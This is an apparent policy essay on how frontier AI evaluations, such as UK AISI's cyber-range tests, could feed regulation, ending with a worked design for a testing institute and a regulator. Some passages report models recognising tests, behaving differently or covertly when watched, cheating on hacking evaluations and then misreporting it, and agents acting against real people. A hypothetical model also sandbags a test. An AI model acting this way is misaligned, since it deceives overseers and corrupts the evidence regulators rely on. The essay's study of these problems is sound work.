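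Another tester's results make that last question more pressing. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A test on a network without defenders can't show whether this weakness at avoiding detection matters. Irregular's and UK AISI's results don't contradict each other, since a network can be well protected without being fully hardened. But a reader who saw only Irregular's results might have been slower to agree with the "Critical" rating.

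UK AISI's judgement still seems reasonable. The institute claimed only that the results "support" the rating, not that they prove it. Both models succeeded every time they finished, on a network with no planted weakness. The institute also regards the result as a minimum, because better tools, more computing power or human guidance could improve it. But calling the judgement reasonable partly depends on the view that wrongly rating a model below Critical is worse than wrongly rating it Critical. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the forthcoming Astra had reached the threshold. Someone more worried about restricting useful software might want to see a successful attack from outside the network, against active defenders, before agreeing.

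The NCSC used the same results for a different decision. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he urged organisations to fix known flaws within hours and to take offline any systems they couldn't maintain, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Because the advice is sensible even if the models turn out less dangerous than they look, the NCSC could justify it on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to take Astra off the market.

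### The choices inside a test

UK AISI had to decide what to test long before anyone considered a rating. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles and later built its own simulated networks, based on its thinking about which risks AI might pose. Tests on a simulated hospital, power company, or firm that keeps its data in the cloud would have measured something different from tests on Zero Energy. Experts can judge which simulation is realistic, but deciding whether to worry first about stolen research or about hospitals means setting priorities.

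Testers also choose how much time and computing power to give a model. UK AISI has found that allowing models more computing power changes their measured ability, and even how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. A newspaper could then have reported that the model usually fails, without getting any fact about the test wrong. A low limit might be fair for assessing what a casual criminal could afford to do, but not what a foreign intelligence service could do.

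The choice of comparison also affects the assessment. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra never failed. On Irregular's individual network attack tasks, the same two models averaged 94% and 100%. The easier tasks left little room for improvement, and the results on the harder network didn't show how much the older model could already do. UK AISI could also have compared the models with human attackers or measured how much they help one, though Help Net Security notes that it didn't measure that help. This may be the more important comparison for a regulator, as it was in the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. The NCSC compared the simulation with real networks, many of which may be less secure.

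Finally, someone has to set the threshold. Here, OpenAI set it by defining "Critical", and UK AISI considered whether OpenAI's models met that definition. No minister or legislature decided that this was the right level of danger, or that OpenAI's interpretation of "hardened" was the right one.

Evaluators can handle these choices in different ways.

| Choice | What evaluators can disclose | What they can set in advance | What a political authority can decide |
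|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | How the simulation differs from real networks | The goal, and what counts as success | Which harms and targets matter most |
| How hard to push the model | Time, cost, tools and safeguards used | A minimum effort and number of runs | Which kind of attacker to plan for |
| Whom to compare it with | Results against several comparators | The main comparison | Whether to act on total risk or only on the risk that AI adds |
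| Where to set the threshold | How close the result is, and what is uncertain | Which results would count as meeting it | The threshold, and who bears the cost of doubt |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and UK AISI did a lot of it in December. It works well for unplanned problems such as the setup error. But readers need expertise to see that a time limit or a missing security team could change the conclusion, and most will remember that the model succeeded every time. Evaluators can help by reporting how the result changes with each choice, for example by giving success rates after 10, 20 and 40 hours instead of a single total.

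Evaluators can also commit themselves before a test, as they would if outside specialists reviewed their methods in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The prediction lets readers see that the result surprised the people who built the test. If the institute had also stated in advance which results would justify a "Critical" rating, its agreement with OpenAI would have been easier to judge. That statement would have had to cover partial cases, such as a model that succeeds only from inside the network.

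A political authority can take over the choices that depend on how bad each kind of error is, without setting an exact ratio of misses to false alarms. A legislature could let a regulator restrict a model if a serious attack is more likely than not or, more cautiously, if the developer can't rule one out. Chemical laws make a similar distinction between substances that "present" a danger and those that "may present" one. With the standard set by law, evaluators could report what they found without guessing how cautious the country wants to be.

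Some judgements would stay with the testers under any law. Only people who understand the technical records can decide whether a model's strategy was new or whether a shortcut should count as a success, and a minister who decided these questions would be interfering with the science. Testers can record the doubtful cases and report the total both with and without them, as pathologists could do with borderline slides.

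## Which of these designs suit frontier AI evaluation?

Recording the doubtful cases makes a result easier to use, but a regulator also needs to know whether another tester would have reached the same result. AI evaluators work under worse conditions than toxicologists. Their results usually concern one company's product. They mostly get access with that company's consent, often shortly before release, and they must keep much of what they learn secret. The company can also change the model after they test it.

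Regulators can also have very little time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run the model, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. A regulator would have had about four days to act on it before people could download the model, and would have been dealing with a company in Beijing.

### How far can the results be trusted?

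To study how much an evaluation depends on its setup, nine government bodies, including UK AISI, gave two unnamed models hacking puzzles under varying conditions (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). On one set of 79 puzzles, the stronger model solved 67.5% with the ordinary prompt and 62% when testers asked it to reason step by step. A law for models scoring above 65% would have covered it only with the ordinary prompt. For each model, results on about half the puzzles changed between attempts. Doubling the stronger model's computing allowance on a harder set hardly helped, because the model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Extra computing power has mattered in UK AISI's other tests, so testers have no general rule for how much is enough.

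Test software also affects safety scores. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three models on four safety benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, choices about how to run the test explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. Differences between frontier models may be larger, but a claim that one model is "safer" than another means little without details of how the test was run. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that UK AISI and its American counterpart don't use standard methods. The international network of government institutes finished its first shared guidance in July 2026, partly to make evaluations comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

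Many models can also tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real users, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, and may not act differently if it does.

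The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its visible reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that look most artificial may also be the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model guessed that the evaluators wanted it to go ahead with the hazardous task, and did so. OpenAI and Apollo Research intervened more directly by suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test, and the model acted covertly more often, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had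 small effects at most.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI checked 475 hacking runs for each of five models and found that the share with cheating attempts ranged from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models looked up the answers online. One tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems after testers mistakenly gave it an unsolvable task. When testers asked afterwards, the models admitted doing wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

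*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". This difficulty affects some results more than others. If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 and testers have checked for cheating, a different prompt is unlikely to change the conclusion that it has the ability. It matters more for a failed attempt, a five-point gap between two models or a refusal rate from a test the model may have recognised.

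### Matching the devices to AI

An assessment can gain legal force through an automatic trigger, adoption by a regulator, court review or use as evidence. The designs differ in which of these they prevent.

| Device | Route to legal force it closes | Price in influence | Fit for frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Makes court review less likely, but leaves the others open | Low, though readers may take it as permission to ignore the result | Good if it names who does decide |
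| Peer review | None, and it makes adoption easier | Low, unless delay makes the result useless | Good for methods, poor for each new model |
| Separate body | None by itself | High if the regulator needn't reply | Good if the body has its own funds and a right to publish |
| Adoption step | Automatic effect | Moderate, since the regulator can delay or refuse | Best, if it has a deadline |
| Automatic trigger | None, and it opens the way to court review | None at first, but opponents turn on the assessor | Poor for bans, fair for duties to retest or report |
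| Use limit | Whichever use the statute names | High if regulators can't use the results | Fair for documents that companies volunteer, poor for test results |

An automatic trigger is least suitable when the consequence is severe. If the limit is 65% and a model scores 67.5%, its developer has a strong incentive to challenge the prompt, the software and the tester. Fixed limits also go out of date. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A trigger is easier to defend when a wrong result does little harm, for instance when a high score only obliges the developer to allow more tests.

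Peer review and a disclaimer add little burden, provided that the reviewers examine the method before a model arrives for testing, but neither requires anyone to act on the results. A limit on how the results may be used does harm if it keeps them from the regulator, and a developer could argue that H.R. 9363 has this effect.

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models for the NSA. It argues that these centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so adding a separate assessment step need not take long. Its earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a new centre of this kind under the Commerce Department. Such a centre could pay more than the civil service, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries. A small version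 might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but similar centres have taken 12 to 18 months to set up.

Either arrangement would protect assessors better from the companies than from the government. An agency sponsors each centre, sets its goals and decides whether to renew its contract, and the proposal acknowledges past complaints of micromanagement. The new laboratory would also help promote exports of American AI, so it would have the same conflict of interest as CAISI.

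The adoption step fits best because it requires a regulator to explain why a result in a simulation matters outside it, and whether it still applies to the product that people can now use. After UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An automatic trigger would have based legal consequences on safeguards that OpenAI had already updated.

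### One agency, two kinds of crash test

US car safety is a useful precedent because, like frontier AI evaluation, it concerns named products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets legal safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, as the policy site PolicyRisk explains. NHTSA buys some cars to check compliance and can order a recall if one fails.

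The same agency awards new cars up to five stars for how well they protect people. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement* describes the ratings as information "beyond what is required by Federal law". Each rating combines one frontal and two side crash tests with an assessment of how easily the car rolls over. A car with a poor rating can stay on sale if it meets the legal standards.

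Congress gave the ratings one legal consequence. Cars built since September 2007 must display them on the showroom label, under the rule in NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program NCAP Safety Labeling* (2006). This is a mild automatic trigger, because the manufacturer only has to show the result, not improve it.

The ratings changed cars anyway. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) calls this "regulation by information" and recalls that manufacturers who had fought the programme came to support it when buyers favoured cars with good scores. It also criticises "starflation" and tests that had hardly changed in 40 years. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the rating a "participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars. Congress had required an update, which NHTSA adopted in 2024 and then delayed.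 The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also praises the ratings in *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0* as a "non-regulatory" way to encourage safer designs.

NHTSA's experience suggests that one agency can both inform buyers and enforce the law, as long as the two programmes have different names, tests and consequences. But NHTSA has advantages that AI evaluators lack. It can buy a car without the manufacturer's permission, whereas evaluators must ask the developer for access to an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. NHTSA also publishes its test procedures, while AI evaluators keep many tasks secret. Finally, a car can't recognise a crash test and change its behaviour, as an AI model might, although Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

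The ratings also work because buyers want to survive a crash. A company choosing an AI model similarly cares whether outsiders can hijack it, so a public rating of that risk could change what developers build. The company has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger attack a hospital. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for regulation where the people at risk aren't the customers.

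### Does an evaluator need legal power?

Transformer reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The company safety documents that credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities listed none found by CAISI. UK AISI has no legal power either, so legal power can't explain that difference. But UK AISI has far more money and more than three times the staff than CAISI, and nobody had told it to stop publishing.

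Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make a broader case against waiting. They argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and the industry employs or funds many of those researchers. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect, since those companies disputed strong evidence, while the evidence about some AI risks is thin.

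Their main proposal doesn't depend on it, though. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can be a reason to put off banning a model, but it is also a reason to require registration and testing now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and describe the cost of registering a model as practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but less so for an independent risk assessment of every frontier system, which is also on the list.

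The argument against binding force is that companies would show evaluators less. CAISI gained access without the power to demand it. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that those earlier agreements didn't provide for public transparency and left out some frontier companies.

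Force doesn't always reduce access either. Anthropic offered the government more access during the export controls in June, although it was trying to get its product back on sale at the time. Greater legal clarity might also ease some of the companies' complaints. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed.

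It is harder to observe whether a developer is candid than whether it gives access. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later find the document. Companies therefore have a reason to keep quiet even without a regulator. The proposed remedy is to require the documents and let courts compare one developer's with another's. Developers would then have to write something, but they would also have a reason to keep it bland.

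A law could require developers to give an evaluator access to their most capable models without attaching automatic legal consequences to the results. A company then couldn't retaliate for an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. The law couldn't compel engineers to volunteer which part of a system worries them most, but protecting documents shared voluntarily might encourage them to do so, if regulators remained free to use the test results.

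Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, though from a more cautious start. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article led by Bommasani for asking for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, and for not disclosing five authors' ties to companies. The California report, which the state's governor requested, recommends "trust but verify". Developers would publish more about their systems, outside testers with some legal protection would check their claims, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release. The report accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so policymakers needn't wait for a disaster. It takes no position on any particular bill. How much a regulator should know before restricting a product is still disputed, and depends on how bad each kind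 of mistake would be.

In its 2024 *Recommendations*, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed how the federal government could move from evidence to action on AI models that anyone can download. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting these models, or to rule out restricting them in the future. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen for each risk, and then consider responses listed beforehand. It also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and a downloadable one matching it.

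In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had done this work. Parts of the plan survive in practice. CAISI and UK AISI now publish estimates of that runway in months, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it was willing to act. But the public thresholds that were supposed to connect such estimates to government action are missing. The government's threshold for hacking ability is classified, and the letter to Anthropic gave no facts.

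### A design worked through

Suppose a country has a testing institute and a separate AI regulator, and that developers must lend their most capable models to the institute six weeks before release. One developer submits a model called Alder. The institute and the regulator have already agreed that the comparison with models on sale matters most. This follows advice from France's AI institute, which UK AISI summarises, to begin with the decision that a test will inform. Two weeks later, the institute reports this result:

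> With its hacking safeguards off, Alder 2.0 had 20 runs of up to 40 hours each to take control of a simulated company network that nobody was defending. It succeeded in 9, and in two of those it exploited a fault in the simulation. The best model already on sale succeeded in 1 of 20.

A reader can count the two doubtful runs as successes or failures. If Alder and the older model were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large in under 1% of such comparisons with the doubtful runs counted as successes, or about 4% with them counted as failures. Alder is therefore probably better at this task, but its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 68%, using 95% confidence intervals for the two counts. If a law set a threshold at a 40% success rate, 20 runs would be too few to show whether Alder met it.

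The report also carries a status clause: "This is not a finding that Alder is safe or unsafe to release. The AI regulator decides that, and must respond within 14 days." This tells readers who is responsible, which a statement that the institute isn't a regulator would not do. The statute supports the clause by providing that no licence, duty or purchasing ban may depend on the report alone. Another agency that wants to rely on the result must give its own reasons, so the institute avoids the position the health department was in over its list of carcinogens.

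Courts can still admit the measurements as evidence, but not the institute's opinions about risk. American courts treat accident investigators' work in much the same way. Without the measurements, a hospital that suffered an attack would struggle to prove what the model could do before release.

The institute must publish within ten days of finishing, without asking a minister for permission. The developer gets three of those days to point out factual errors, and can attach a reply. The institute may withhold test tasks and details that would help an attacker, as long as it describes the kind of material it withheld. Canada's AI institute has argued for a similar balance between openness about methods and "selective disclosure".

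The regulator can take no action, order more tests or open a case, and it must publish its reasons whichever it chooses. The American mine regulator gets 60 days to answer its scientific advisers, but Alder would be on sale by then. If the regulator misses its 14-day deadline, the developer may release the model and anyone may ask a court to order a reply. A more cautious legislature could keep the model off the market until the regulator answers, but the regulator could then block a release by delaying its answer.

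Suppose the regulator opens a case. It asks for evidence that the simulation couldn't provide, and learns that outside testers got past Alder's safeguards in six hours and that many small firms have networks about as weak as the simulated one. It concludes that general release would create a "serious risk", the finding its statute requires before it can act, and limits Alder to vetted customers until the developer repairs the safeguards. The finding covers only version 2.0 with the safeguards the testers examined, and lapses after 60 days unless the regulator renews it. The developer can sue the regulator, which must then explain why a network without defenders is a fair guide to real ones. The institute isn't the defendant in that suit, though its staff might have to testify.

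### Where it could fail

Alder might detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. The institute would then report a score of perhaps 0 out of 20, and the regulator, with a deadline to meet, would be inclined to accept this reassuring result. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, but those signs may not appear there. The regulator would have to treat a low score as weak evidence of safety, which is difficult to defend in court against a company whose model has passed every test.

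The developer could also change Alder after the test. Requiring the developer to report changes would help, and the institute could check for them from outside. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used the statistical method behind CAISI's rankings to detect when a company has swapped the model behind its public interface. They also found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for some entire safety benchmarks, so repeat checks could be short. These checks might not reveal a change to a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests.

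An evaluator may have to suspend testing. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the simulation. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most evaluation work only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Under a six-week rule, a model submitted in mid-August could have reached the market untested. The law would need to provide for such pauses, perhaps by letting a second approved laboratory do the testing.

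Politicians could avoid the publication rule by classifying the results or replacing the institute's director. A regulator without enough technical staff could meet every deadline by announcing that it needed more tests. The duty to lend a model wouldn't reach a developer like Moonshot, which can publish its weights from abroad. The institute would get such a model when everyone else did, and the regulator could use a finding to restrict companies that offer the model but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

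The most basic problem is that neither Britain nor the United States has a regulator with clear powers over frontier models themselves. UK AISI could adopt the result statement and the publication rule without new legislation, and it already does something close to both. Requiring someone else to respond by a deadline would take an Act of Parliament, and Parliament would first have to decide who should have to respond.
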